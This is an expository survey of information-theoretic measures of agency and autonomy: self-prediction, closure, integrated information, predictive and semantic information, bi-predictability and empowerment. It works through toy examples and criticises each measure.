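| Unique to the system | A memory with no trace outside | A* and A |
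| Unique to the environment | The fair bit that the bit-matcher copies | Inflow |
| Synergistic: only the two together supply it | The lamp and its button | A and inflow |

A* therefore assigns all the shared information to the system. A assigns it to the environment, but includes the synergistic information, which the system provides only jointly with the environment. Non-trivial closure is the shared information minus the synergistic information. The concept of the split is clearer than how to calculate it, because researchers have proposed several incompatible formulas for the four parts.

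The bit-matcher scores zero on both A* and A at every error rate, because it has no memory and each action is independent of the one before. Its inflow is 1 − h(e), which is zero for the coin-flipper, so the coin-flipper is informationally closed, though only trivially. Randomness alone therefore doesn't raise A* or A. But the result depends on what counts as the system's state. If the errors come from a generator that cycles through 2²⁰ states, and the generator is part of the system, A* rises to at least 20 bits, even though the matcher looks the same from outside.

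Estimating these quantities from continuous data, such as the positions of animals, can take many observations. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), by Anil Seth, uses linear regression instead. One regression predicts a variable from the past of its environment alone, and another adds the variable's own past. G-autonomy is the logarithm of the ratio of the first regression's error variance to the second's. For Gaussian variables, half the base-2 logarithm of this ratio is exactly the conditional self-prediction. If the variable's own past cuts the error variance from 4 to 1, for example, the ratio is 4 and the conditional self-prediction is one bit. Seth tested the measure on a simulation of predation, in which evolutionary adaptation increased it. But a linear regression can't detect the synergy between the lamp and its button, so G-autonomy would be zero there,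 although A is one bit.

### Individuals as systems that predict themselves

Krakauer and colleagues use these quantities to find biological individuals. They propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. This definition doesn't rely on features such as membranes or reproduction. Most worker ants never reproduce, for example, and many colonies never produce new colonies, yet a colony persists and adapts. A virus replicates only by using its host's machinery. Under this definition, individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals, as a body contains cells.

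"The Information Theory of Individuality" distinguishes three forms of individuality. The first, organismal individuality, is measured by A*. In its account, organisms share a lot of information with their environments through adaptation and learning. The second, colonial individuality, is measured by A and describes microbial colonies, which share less information with their surroundings and depend on continuing interaction with them. The third, measured by the inflow, covers structures that the environment drives, such as vortices in a fluid with a temperature gradient.

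The biological labels are less secure than the algebra. The earlier version, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), predicted that communities with strong synergy would have a high A* − A, but synergy lowers that difference. The later version, from 2020, uses A for colonies instead. A* is also a questionable sign of adaptation. In the 2020 paper's worked example, a two-state system has a high A* and a low inflow when it responds strongly to an environment that rarely changes. The paper describes this as adaptation, in which the system has internalised information from outside, but the system could simply be copying. A device that always repeats the environment's last state is not adapted, yet it has an A* of about 0.86 bits if the environment reverses only 2% of the time.

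### A switch that someone kicks

A switch that turns on and off at random shows how self-prediction can peak between two extremes. At each step, if the switch is on, it falls to off with probability 0.1. If it is off, a kick turns it on with probability k. In the long run, it is on for a fraction k/(k + 0.1) of the time.

| Kick probability k | Time spent on | Uncertainty about the next state | Uncertainty left when the current state is known | Self-prediction A* |
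|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.01 | 9% | 0.44 bits | 0.12 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 0.06 | 37.5% | 0.95 bits | 0.38 bits | 0.57 bits |
| 0.3 | 75% | 0.81 bits | 0.57 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

Without kicks, the switch eventually turns off and stays off. Its next state is then certain, so the current state has no uncertainty to reduce. At k = 0.9, the switch will be on at the next step with probability 0.9 whether it is on or off now, so its current state doesn't help predict the next one. Self-prediction needs a state that varies but also persists, and it peaks at k ≈ 0.06. This is below k = 0.1, where the switch spends half its time on, because rarer kicks also make the off state last longer.

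This peak depends on holding the chance of falling at 0.1. If the kicks and the falls both have probability q, then A* = 1 − h(q), which rises steadily towards one bit as the switch becomes less random. In this case, the switch whose current state best predicts its next one almost never changes, but is equally likely to be on or off when first observed.

A also depends on where the kicks come from. If they arise inside the switch and the environment has no effect, A equals A*, about 0.57 bits at k = 0.06. If the environment delivers the kicks instead, and a kick does nothing to a switch that is already on, then someone who knows whether a kick is coming can better predict the switch's next state from its current one. For example, without a kick, an off switch will certainly stay off. A rises to about 0.7 bits, and the non-trivial closure is −0.13 bits. Moving a cause from the system to the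 environment therefore increases the system's conditional self-prediction, which is an odd result for a measure of autonomy.

### Observing a system and intervening in it

An experimenter can tell the weather vane apart from the switch with the lamp by changing their states. If someone turns the vane by hand, it soon points into the wind again. If someone flips the switch, it tends to stay where it is, and the lamp follows. Bertschinger and colleagues build on this to define a causal measure for systems whose interactions are known, replacing the observed states with states that an experimenter sets independently of everything else. Causal self-prediction is then zero for the vane and 0.53 bits for the switch. The measure doesn't resolve the case of the lamp with the button, because the lamp and the visitor jointly cause the next state and no experiment could attribute it to just one of them.

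The result of an intervention depends on how often the experimenter chooses each state. In their causal version of A*, Bertschinger and colleagues use the frequencies with which the states normally occur. A related measure, effective information, makes every state equally likely. For the kicked switch at k = 0, both the original and causal versions of A* are zero because the switch is always off. Effective information is about 0.76 bits, because a switch that someone turns on will probably still be on at the next step. It falls to 0.60 bits at k = 0.06 and to zero at k = 0.9, with no peak in between. So for this switch, A*'s maximum at intermediate k depends on how often the switch is in each state as well as on how it works.

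*Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) applies equally likely interventions to the theory of individuality. It argues that a flexible response to the environment is a property of how the system and its surroundings interact, not of the states they happen to pass through. This seems right for a capacity that a system rarely uses, but equal weighting gives impossible or fatal states as much influence as ordinary ones.

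### Ninety-seven agents that solved the same task

Albantakis compared these measures on the small artificial agents that evolved to navigate in simulation. Each agent had sensors, three motors and up to four internal units, all either on or off. Every unit followed a deterministic rule, and evolution shaped both the rules and the wiring.

The agents had to follow a path on which symbols marked left and right turns. In the simplest task, the two symbols always had the same meanings. In the other two tasks, one with two symbols and one with four, the meanings changed at random between trials, so an agent could do well by finding out what a symbol meant and remembering it. Albantakis ran evolution 50 times for each task and took one agent from the end of each run. All 50 agents from the simplest task completed every path, as did 31 from the two-symbol memory task and 16 from the four-symbol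 one. Albantakis compared these 97 agents.

Conditional self-prediction tracked the task. Calculated with the last four sensor states held fixed, it was close to zero for the simplest task and about one bit for both memory tasks, with little variation among agents that had solved the same task. In the two-symbol task, the bit probably recorded which symbol meant left. None of the agents in the four-symbol task used both of the sensors that encoded the symbols, which may explain why they didn't need more than one bit. (Two of them used neither sensor, so their bit presumably recorded something else.)

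This bit originally came from the environment, so holding a longer history fixed might remove it. If the history is long enough, A can include only traces of a starting state that later inputs never erased and internal noise that the system's state preserves. This makes A harder to interpret as autonomy, because it would exclude something a person learned ten years ago and still acts on, but include a device's stored record of its own old coin tosses. Albantakis suggests that memory makes a system independent of its immediate surroundings and that a measure shouldn't discount it entirely.

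Unconditional self-prediction, A*, differed between the tasks and was highest in agents with loops between their internal units, but its correlation with the entropy of the agent's state was 0.99. This correlation follows almost by definition, because A* is the entropy of the next state minus the uncertainty that remains when the current state is known, and a deterministic agent has little remaining uncertainty apart from new sensor inputs. For a deterministic system, A* therefore mostly measures how many states it visits, so a clock with a minute hand would have a higher A* than a clock with only an hour hand.

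Interventions revealed differences in wiring that did not show up in observation. The causal version of A varied substantially among agents that had solved the same task. It was still higher for the memory tasks, and it correlated with the observed version at 0.70. Intervention reversed the order of the tasks on a compression-based measure of complexity. The two measures of closure, inflow and non-trivial closure, differed little between tasks.

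Albantakis also measured how much of each action came directly from the internal units and how much from the sensors. The calculation identifies the states that actually caused a motor's state, then divides the causal strength between internal units and sensors using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each contributor with its average marginal contribution. The internal share varied widely within every task and did not correlate with any other proposed measure of autonomy. One agent from the simplest task had a high internal share even though its causal self-prediction was low. A system can evidently produce its own actions without having much control over its own future states, so measuring agency probably requires assessing actions separately.

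### Integration and the agent's boundary

All of these measures need a boundary between the system and its environment. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be divided between the two in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is about a million for 20 variables. Krakauer and colleagues suggest starting with a small system and adding variables as long as its individuality increases and its inflow falls. But adding a variable never reduces A* or A, so without a penalty for size, the procedure could keep adding variables from the environment. They accept that a precise boundary needs such a penalty but don't choose one.

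Later work has tried to fill this gap. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* looks for a group of species that predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and becomes less predictable when anything is added. Since A* can't fall when the group grows, that definition needs a score that takes size into account. *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations* (2026) argues that causal relations alone can't determine the boundary of a self-determining system, and that one also has to know which things constitute others, as cells constitute an animal.

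Researchers have also studied autonomy using integrated information, a measure from a theory of consciousness. To calculate it, one cuts the system into two parts, replaces the signals that cross the cut with noise, and measures how much the system's behaviour changes. Integrated information is the smallest change that any such cut produces, so it is zero if the system consists of two parts that don't interact. In the theory, the system's boundary encloses the set of elements with the most integrated information. In Albantakis's study, integrated information was zero for every agent without loops between its internal units, including some that completed every path.

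The calculation is usually feasible only for very small systems. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, made it tractable for infinitely large ones by using a simplified measure and a version of the Ising model in which every magnet influences every other equally. If J is the strength of the influence, the average alignment m settles where

m = tanh(Jm).

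For J below 1 the magnets have no overall direction. Just above 1, they start to align, with m ≈ √(3(J − 1)).

Here the least damaging cut isolates a single magnet. In a system of N magnets, this weakens the influence on each of the others by only one part in N, but it affects all N of them. The total change therefore stays finite as N grows and depends on how sensitive the alignment is to J. Near the critical point J = 1, the alignment is extremely sensitive, and the integrated information is approximately

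φ ≈ (√3/4) / √(J − 1).

It is about 4 at J = 1.01 and 43 at J = 1.0001, and grows without limit as J approaches 1 from above. The companion paper, *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018), notes that the value per magnet tends to zero except at the critical point. Aguilera and Di Paolo infer that a large system that needs to stay integrated as it grows may have to remain near a critical point.

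They then split the magnets into an "agent", whose magnets influence one another with strength r, and an environment, whose magnets interact only with the agent, with strength c in both directions. The critical point is now at r + c² = 2. Near it, integrated information diverges both for the agent alone and for the agent and environment together, so its absolute size doesn't show which is the more integrated unit. But the agent's value is proportional to r and the combined value is proportional to c², with the same constant of proportionality. The agent is therefore more integrated when r is greater than c², which at the critical point means c < 1. For instance, the boundary goes around the agent alone when c = 0.8, since r is 1.36 and c² is 0.64, but around both the agent and the environment when c = 1.2, since r is then 0.56 and c² is 1.44.

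This gives a definite answer to a problem that the autonomy measures leave open. The answer is plausible because something that interacts more strongly with its surroundings than with itself is hardly a separate unit. In another model, Aguilera and Di Paolo tuned an agent with two internal regions to stay integrated in five environments with c between 0.8 and 1.2. Each region reinforced itself and inhibited the other. The tuned agent's integrated information diverged for every c between about −1.21 and 1.21, so the agent no longer needed precise adjustment to one environment.

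However, the results depend on how the environment is treated. The original theory treats everything outside the system as noise. Aguilera and Di Paolo found that this produces false divergences away from the critical point in large systems, so they let the environment behave normally instead. Finding a system's boundary also doesn't establish that the system is an agent. A block of identical magnets near its critical point is highly integrated, but it has no goals and takes no actions. Integration could at most help identify a system, and another measure would then have to assess its agency.

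### Five measures of intentional action

In 2026, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, combined several of these ideas in a model of intention. They wanted to recognise intentional actions from observable behaviour alone, without assuming a goal or a mind. From neuroscientific accounts of human intention they took five features and gave each an information measure. An action counts as intentional to the degree that it has all five. The bit-matcher with an error rate of 0.11 shows how they work:

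| Feature | Requirement | Bit-matcher with e = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The action is uncertain even when the surrounding events are known | 0.5 bits |
| Control | The action happens although some event made it less likely | 2.2 bits for each error |
| Memory | Past actions carry information about the next one | 0 bits |
| Endogeny | No single event says much about the next action, given the previous action | Not met: one event carries 0.5 bits |
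| Complexity | Several events together carry information that none carries alone | 0 bits |

Memory is self-prediction applied to actions, with a longer past. Endogeny, adapted from Bertschinger and colleagues, requires that little information flow in from any single event. Complexity is synergy. The paper proposes that an intentional action responds to the situation as a whole rather than to any one stimulus.

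The model's new term is control, which adds log₂(p/q) bits when an event lowers the probability of an action from p to q and the action happens anyway. Pandžić and colleagues have in mind someone who notices a $20 bill on the way to work and walks on. But the formula scores resisting a distraction and making a mistake the same way. When the bit-matcher errs, its action is one that the world bit had made unlikely, so the model counts the error as control. Averaged over all rounds, the matcher's control score is −e log₂(2e) for error rates e up to one half. The score is zero for the perfect copier and for the coin-flipper, and peaks at about 0.27 bits when the matcher errs 18% of the time. The formula in effect includes Chvykov's hypothesis that mistakes make things look like agents, but it specifies no goal that would determine which actions are mistakes.

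Pandžić and colleagues say that none of the features is sufficient alone, and give the example of someone who picks an action by rolling a die, who has a high conflict score but no memory. But a simple device could have all five features. Suppose a circuit has two outputs. One indicates whether two random inputs differ, with occasional errors, and the other is a bit that rarely changes. The errors produce conflict, the slow bit produces memory, and comparing the inputs produces synergy without either input being informative alone. A third input that seldom appears, and usually but not always forces the first output to 0, adds some control while carrying almost no information on average. This circuit needs only a few logic gates and a source of noise. Having all five features therefore can't be sufficient for intention unless the thresholds exclude such circuits, and the model doesn't set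 any thresholds.

The model has not yet been tested on data. The paper predicts that a random agent, a reflex agent and two kinds of reinforcement learner will score differently, with the highest scores for memory, endogeny and complexity going to the learner that plans with a model of the world. Its prediction that the random agent will have low endogeny conflicts with its formulas, because no event carries any information about a random action, so the agent meets the endogeny requirement perfectly. To give the predicted result, the formulas would have to count independence from single events only when the action also depends on something else, such as the agent's memory or the wider situation.

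## Agency as the use of prediction

Pandžić and colleagues expect a learner that plans with a model of the world to score highest on three of their five measures. Planning requires prediction, and other researchers have tried to measure prediction more directly. The simplest approach is to measure how well a system's past sensor readings predict its later ones.

### Variety that stays predictable

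If S is what a robot senses now and S′ is what it senses next, the one-step predictive information of its sensor stream is

I(S;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|S).

This is the formula for self-prediction applied to the sensor readings instead of the system's whole state. The first term measures the variety of the readings, and the second measures the uncertainty about the next reading given the current one. A robot facing a blank wall scores zero because its readings never vary. A robot whose camera picks up only static also scores zero, because the current reading doesn't help predict the next one. If the camera shows eight scenes equally often, and each scene narrows the next one down to two equally likely possibilities, the score is 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

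A system can have high predictive information without doing anything. A camera bolted in front of a clock scores high because its view is varied and perfectly predictable. The bit-matcher scores zero at every error rate, whether it senses the world bits or its own outcomes, because both are independent from round to round. A device that ignored the world and alternated between 0 and 1 would score about 0.55 bits if it sensed its own outcomes and was equally likely to start with either digit. Predictive information is therefore weak evidence of agency unless the system's own actions produce it.

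### Robots that maximise predictive information

When Nihat Ay, Ralf Der and colleagues adjusted the controls of a simulated robot to increase the predictive information between successive sensor inputs, the robot began to explore in complex ways. According to *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, this rule favours behaviour that often changes the inputs but keeps them predictable. Ay and colleagues also evolved a simulated robot to solve a simple maze, and *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* notes that predictive information reflected how well it performed. In an experiment with a chain of coupled wheeled robots, the predictive information from a single wheel counter was highest when the robots cooperated well enough for the whole chain to navigate.

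*Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* (Martius, Der and Ay, 2013) calculates predictive information over a window of a few time steps, because a robot that keeps changing its behaviour has no stable long-run statistics. The robots learn a simple model that predicts the next sensor readings from the current readings and actions. At every step, the program uses this model to adjust the controller slightly to increase predictive information. The rule leaves out the uncertainty that remains after prediction, on the assumption that the controller hardly affects it. In practice, the rule therefore increases variety by making the robot more sensitive to small disturbances.

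The simplest case is a single neuron that controls one motor. Its state behaves like a ball in a landscape with two valleys. The rule makes the valley that holds the ball shallower until it disappears and the ball rolls into the other one. The rule then does the same to that valley, so the neuron keeps switching, even without noise.

Martius and colleagues applied the rule to the Armband, a simulated ring-shaped robot with 12 hinges and 6 sliding joints. A separate neuron controlled each joint and sensed only that joint's position, so the joints could coordinate only through the body they shared. With fixed controllers, the robot hardly moved. When the controllers adapted quickly enough, the joints began to work together and the ring travelled across the floor, although nobody had given it that goal. It climbed over obstacles or reversed direction when it met them, and it stopped travelling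 as soon as the experimenters switched the adaptation off.

All of this variation came from a deterministic rule acting on the robot's own sensor readings. Machine-learning systems usually explore by adding random numbers to their actions, but Martius and colleagues argue that, for an agent, a random number generator is "alien to the nature of its dynamics". They consider an agent truly autonomous only if it varies its actions by its own internal laws. Their robots are therefore evidence against the suggestion that agency needs randomness, but not against the idea that it needs unpredictability, because an observer can't easily work out where the variation comes from. However, their objection to random numbers depends on where the agent's boundary lies, because a generator built into the robot is as much a part of it as its neurons are.

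To find out whether such robots become more complex as they learn, Martius and Olbrich (2015), in *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, first had to deal with the resolution of the measurements. For deterministic motion, predictive information behaves like

c − D log ε,

where ε is the smallest difference that the measurement can detect and c is a constant. D is the dimension of the motion, roughly the number of independent ways in which it varies. Each halving of ε therefore adds D bits. For the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos with a dimension of about 2.1, measuring twice as finely adds about two bits even though the motion is the same.

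Martius and Olbrich separate this part from a "core complexity" that doesn't depend on resolution. For the Lorenz system, the core complexity was about 3.7 bits without noise, and 2.8, 2.9 and 1.7 bits as they added increasingly strong noise. For this system, then, complexity was highest with no randomness. They also analysed a snake-like robot that rolled sideways or crawled, and a six-legged robot that learned to jump. They recorded the six-legged robot after two, four and eight minutes of learning, and the complexity of its behaviour increased with learning time.

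More complex behaviour isn't necessarily more purposeful, though. Martius and Olbrich note that predictive information at a fixed resolution also increases if a robot makes larger movements. Natural movements such as walking are often simple because all the joints follow a single cycle, but maximising predictive information pushes a robot to vary its movements in as many independent ways as possible. For these experiments they used a simplified rule that produces more coherent movements, so the robots that looked most coordinated weren't fully maximising the measure.

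The robots also had no task to succeed or fail at. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, describe maximising predictive information as a way to discover regularities of the body and its surroundings, which a robot could later use for any task it is given. On that view, predictive information measures preparation for pursuing goals but doesn't include the goals themselves.

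### Information that a system needs to survive

Continued existence is a goal that nobody has to assign. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use it to separate meaningful information from mere correlation. They call the information that a system has about its environment semantic if the system needs it to keep existing. They calculate it as follows:

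1. Divide the world into a system and an environment, and choose a time span, the starting probabilities and a viability function, which measures how well the system still exists at the end.
2. Let the system and environment run, and record the final viability.
3. Start again with the correlations scrambled, so that the system's state says nothing about the environment's. The resulting loss of viability is the value of the information.
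4. Try partial scrambles, which make the system unable to distinguish certain states of the environment. Among those that leave viability unchanged, find the one that preserves the least mutual information. What it preserves is the semantic information.

Rocks swapped between fields are no more likely to crumble within a year, so the information their states carry about the fields has almost no value. A hurricane moved to a different patch of warm ocean also does about as well over the next hour. But a bird that remembers where it hid its winter food will probably starve if it is moved to an unfamiliar forest.

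Suppose a system knows which of two equally likely places contains food, and also has 1,000 bits of information about its environment that don't affect its survival. The mutual information is 1,001 bits, but the semantic information is one bit, because a partial scramble can destroy the other 1,000 without harming the system. Predictive information includes every regularity in what a system senses, whether or not it affects survival.

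Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five locations. It knows exactly which location contains food, walks towards it, and eats once it is within one step. It has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information, but only 1.37 bits are semantic, because the agent can eat immediately if the food is in any of the three middle locations and doesn't need to know which one. Scrambling all the information raised the entropy of the agent's final state by about 22.1 bits. The minimum energy needed to acquire the information could instead have lowered the agent's entropy by only 2.32 bits, so the information reduced entropy 9.5 times as much as using that energy directly.

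To see what this adds to the earlier measures, suppose the bit-matcher stays switched on only if the outcome matches the world. Its viability is the probability that it stays on, given that it has read the world bit and set its action. After a full scramble, viability is 50% at every error rate.

| Error rate e | Chance of staying on | Value of the information | Semantic information |
|---|---|---|---|
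| 0 | 95% | +45 points | 1 bit |
| 0.11 | about 85% | +35 points | 0.5 bits |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 5% | −45 points | 1 bit |

The coin-flipper scores zero on both measures. Unlike entropy and mutual information, the sign of the value also distinguishes the always-right matcher from the always-wrong one. The amount of semantic information is the same for both matchers, because it includes bits that harm the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare such a case to a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

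### Detecting agents by their semantic information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest grading autonomous agency by semantic information, so that a physical system with more of it counts as more of an agent. A researcher could search for the boundary and time span that give the highest score instead of choosing them by hand. This might be a way to find a creature inside a large cellular automaton, which was the problem that Rule 110 posed. Kolchinsky and Wolpert haven't carried out such a search, and they leave open whether it should maximise the value of the information, its amount, or the value per bit.

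The result depends heavily on the viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, because living things have to stay within a tiny fraction of their possible arrangements. But a system can have low entropy without surviving. If the matcher's final state is either on or off, a matcher that is almost certainly off has as little entropy as one that is almost certainly on. The information is therefore worth +0.71 bits under this measure, whether the matcher is always right or always wrong. Their simulation avoids this problem by making death a high-entropy state, but a machine that has switched off can also have low entropy.

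They discuss two alternatives. One is the probability that the system is in a state from which it can maintain itself, as in the table, but nobody can list those states even for a single bacterium. The other is the system's distance from thermodynamic equilibrium, which isn't always defined for a system that exchanges energy with several sources.

The amount of semantic information also depends on the time span. A bird's memory of its food stores makes no difference to whether it is alive in ten seconds, or in a thousand years, when it will be dead in any case. The bird therefore has a lot of semantic information over one winter and almost none over much shorter or longer periods. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest time spans from a tenth of a second to a hundred years. Searching for the best time span is one way to choose, but systems with different natural time spans may then be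 hard to compare.

Information can also be necessary for a system's survival without the system using it. Suppose limestone boulders happen to lie in dry places and granite ones in places with acid rain. Swapping them at random would destroy more limestone, so a boulder's type carries semantic information about its surroundings even though the boulder does nothing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second version of the measure, observed semantic information, scrambles only the information a system acquires from its environment over time. It should exclude the boulders, because they acquire none, and seems the better candidate for detecting agents.

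Agents pursue goals other than survival. A chess program's knowledge of the board has no semantic value unless somebody deletes programs that lose. A thermostat's information about the room's temperature also has none if the cold doesn't damage the thermostat. If someone uses what they know to rescue a child and dies doing so, their information has negative value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert answer that an agent must usually exist to achieve anything else. This supports treating survival as a common requirement, but not as a substitute for an agent's actual goals. They claim only that high semantic information is necessary for life, and perhaps not sufficient.

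### Bi-predictability

A more recent theory measures agency without referring to survival. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, consider a system that observes S, takes an action A and gets an outcome S′. They define bi-predictability as

P = I(S,A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)],

which is the information that the observation and action share with the outcome, as a fraction of the three entropies added together.

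In classical systems P can't exceed one half. The information in the numerator can't be greater than H(S′), nor greater than H(S) + H(A), and the smaller of two numbers is at most half their sum. (The quantum version can reach 1 for entangled particles.)

Under this theory, a system has agency if it meets three conditions:

1. **Choice:** H(A|S) > 0, so the observation doesn't fully determine the action.
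2. **Effect:** I(A;S′|S) > 0, so the action carries information about the outcome beyond what the observation already provides.
3. **Predictive asymmetry:** ΔH = H(S′|S,A) − H(S,A|S′) is not zero, so predicting the outcome from the observation and action leaves a different amount of uncertainty from working backwards.

Hafez and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions. In two batches of 300 simulations, P averaged 0.476 and 0.473, and ΔH was almost exactly zero. They also tested 21 controllers trained by reinforcement learning to make HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, go as fast as possible. The controllers had P = 0.33 ± 0.02 and ΔH = −0.56 ± 0.22 bits. To test language models, they had Llama 3.1 8B converse with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for a total of 4,574 turns. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026) reports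 P = 0.275 ± 0.029 for dialogue.

They interpret the lower values as a cost of agency, but simple algebra explains much of the pattern. Writing out the conditional entropies gives

ΔH = H(S′) − H(S,A).

The asymmetry therefore depends only on the entropy of the outcome and that of the observation and action, not on how the outcome is related to them. Without actions, it is H(S′) − H(S), which is zero for any process whose statistics stay the same over time. A series of coin tosses would pass this test as well as the pendulum did. In the conversations, S was the whole text so far and S′ was only the next prompt, so ΔH should be negative whether or not the model was an agent.

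The values of P are also hard to interpret. If the outcome is perfectly predictable and S and S′ have equal entropy, P is one half without an action variable. Adding an action variable with the same entropy lowers P to one third, because the denominator then has three equal terms. Small samples can produce the same numbers from noise. Hafez and colleagues estimated the entropies from windows of 300 time steps. If every reading in a window were different, each estimated entropy would be log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits, and P would be exactly one half without actions and one third with them. Their readings weren't all different, since ΔH would then be zero for HalfCheetah too. But they would need to repeat the analysis on shuffled data to know how much of the result comes from the sample size.

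P also has a more practical use as an alarm, even if it doesn't measure agency. Hafez and colleagues disturbed the 21 controllers in eight ways, such as adding noise to the sensors or increasing gravity. At least one of P, ΔH and its two components moved more than three standard deviations from its normal value in 89.3% of the 168 trials, compared with 44.0% for the reward. The median delay was 42 measurement windows, compared with 184 for the reward. Using four signals gives more chances of an alarm than using one, but each signal alone still detected about 70% of the disturbances. Hafez and colleagues didn't measure false alarms on separate undisturbed runs. In the conversations, P and ΔH detected every inserted contradiction, change of topic and irrelevant remark. P followed the similarity of the texts in 29 of 34 test conditions, but followed an AI judge's ratings of quality in only 15.

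### The three conditions applied to the bit-matcher

For the bit-matcher, let S be the world bit and S′ the outcome. P is then 0.71/3 ≈ 0.24 at every error rate, so it can't distinguish the copier from the coin-flipper. The three conditions do distinguish them:

| Error rate e | Choice, H(A\|S) | Effect, I(A;S′\|S) | Asymmetry, ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.11 | 0.5 bits | 0.32 bits | −0.5 bits |
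| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.71 bits | −1 bit |

The coin-flipper passes all three conditions with the highest scores, while the perfect copier fails them all. The conditions also overlap. Effect can't exceed choice, so any system that meets the effect condition also meets the choice condition. If S′ is the next observation and the statistics are stable, the asymmetry ΔH equals −H(A|S), which is choice with a minus sign. That applies to HalfCheetah, whose ΔH of −0.56 bits probably reflects how uncertain its actions were given its recorded state. Some of that uncertainty may have come from the analysis, which sorted each sensor reading into one of only three bins. A controller that always responded the same way to the same exact reading could therefore appear to have a choice.

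Hafez and colleagues could reply that the outcome should also include the world bit. If S′ is the pair of world bit and outcome, ΔH is zero for the fair coin-flipper, so the coin-flipper fails the asymmetry condition. But ΔH is about 0.006 bits for a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, and the condition only requires ΔH to differ from zero. This biased coin also has 0.97 bits of choice and 0.69 bits of effect, so it still counts as an agent.

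They could instead accept that the coin is an agent but say it lacks intelligence. In their theory, intelligence also requires a system to learn, monitor how well its predictions are working, and adapt what it observes and does. They conclude that current AI systems have agency but not intelligence. Accepting the coin fits the abstract of a later version of *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, which defines agency as the capacity to choose actions that affect outcomes and mentions no asymmetry condition. It doesn't fit the original preprint's description of agency as the capacity to act on predictions, since a coin uses no predictions. Asymmetry is also the only one of the three conditions that a fair coin could fail while affecting the outcome, so without it any such coin would count as an agent.

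The later abstract attributes the lower P of agents to "responsive action", and *The Informational Cost of Agency* explains this as the cost of making actions depend on observations. This part of the theory is mathematically sound. When A depends on S, their joint entropy is less than H(S) + H(A), so P can't reach one half. For the bit-matcher, even if the outcome could be anything, P can't exceed 1/3 for the perfect copier or 0.43 at e = 0.11, but it can still reach 1/2 for the coin-flipper. The cost of agency is therefore largest for the copier, which fails every condition for agency, and zero for the coin-flipper, which meets them all.

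Requiring the action to depend on the observation, I(S;A) > 0, would resolve part of this conflict by excluding the coin and keeping the matcher that errs 11% of the time. However, it would also include a matcher that errs 49% of the time, whose action carries only about 0.0003 bits about the world. Excluding that matcher would require a threshold or a graded score.

It also wouldn't help the perfect copier, which still has no choice. Hafez and colleagues could say that a deterministic system has a choice if the recorded observation leaves out some of what determines its actions, but choice would then measure what the observer failed to record. They cite random sampling as the evidence that language models have a choice, so the same model would stop being an agent if a user set it to always produce the most likely next word. The effect condition has a similar problem. The copier's action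 influences its outcome, but the score is zero because the copier always responds to the same world bit with the same action. To detect that influence, a measure has to take into account what would happen if the copier acted differently, as empowerment does.

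## Agency as power over what happens next

Empowerment is the most information that a system's actions could carry about what the system senses afterwards. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as something that animals and robots could usefully pursue when they have no more specific goal. If A is an action and S′ is the next sensor reading, then

E = max I(A;S′),

where the maximum is over all possible probabilities for the actions. This is the capacity of the channel from the system's actions to its sensors. For n steps, A becomes a sequence of n actions, all chosen in advance, and S′ becomes the reading after the last one.

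Different actions can have the same result, and one action can have several possible results, so simply counting the available actions would be a poor measure of a system's power over what happens next. Klyubin and colleagues treat results as different only if the system can sense the difference. For example, turning a page with the left hand or the right hand has the same result for a reader who notices only which page is showing, but different results for a reader who also feels their hands move.

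### Counting reachable cells

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the same three researchers put a simulated agent on an endless grid. The agent can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is, and it senses its own position. It can reach 5 cells in one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. There are 25 possible sequences of two actions, but many end in the same place, so the agent can reach only 13 cells and its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. In a corner between two walls, the same agent could reach only 3 cells in one step and 6 in two, so its empowerment would be 1.58 and 2.58 bits.

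Klyubin and colleagues then added a box. On the open grid, five-step empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits everywhere. A box that can't move blocks some paths, so empowerment falls to as little as 5.86 bits near it. If the agent can push the box, it can also influence where the box ends up, and empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits. Empowerment rises only if the agent senses where the box is. Otherwise it stays at 5.93 bits everywhere.

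Counting works here because each sequence of actions has one definite result. When results are uncertain, the definition of mutual information gives

E = max [H(S′) − H(S′|A)].

The first term is the variety of the results, and the second is the uncertainty about the result when the action is known. If the floor is so slippery that every action leads to one of the five nearest cells at random, the variety is still 2.32 bits, but the uncertainty is also 2.32 bits, so the agent has no empowerment.

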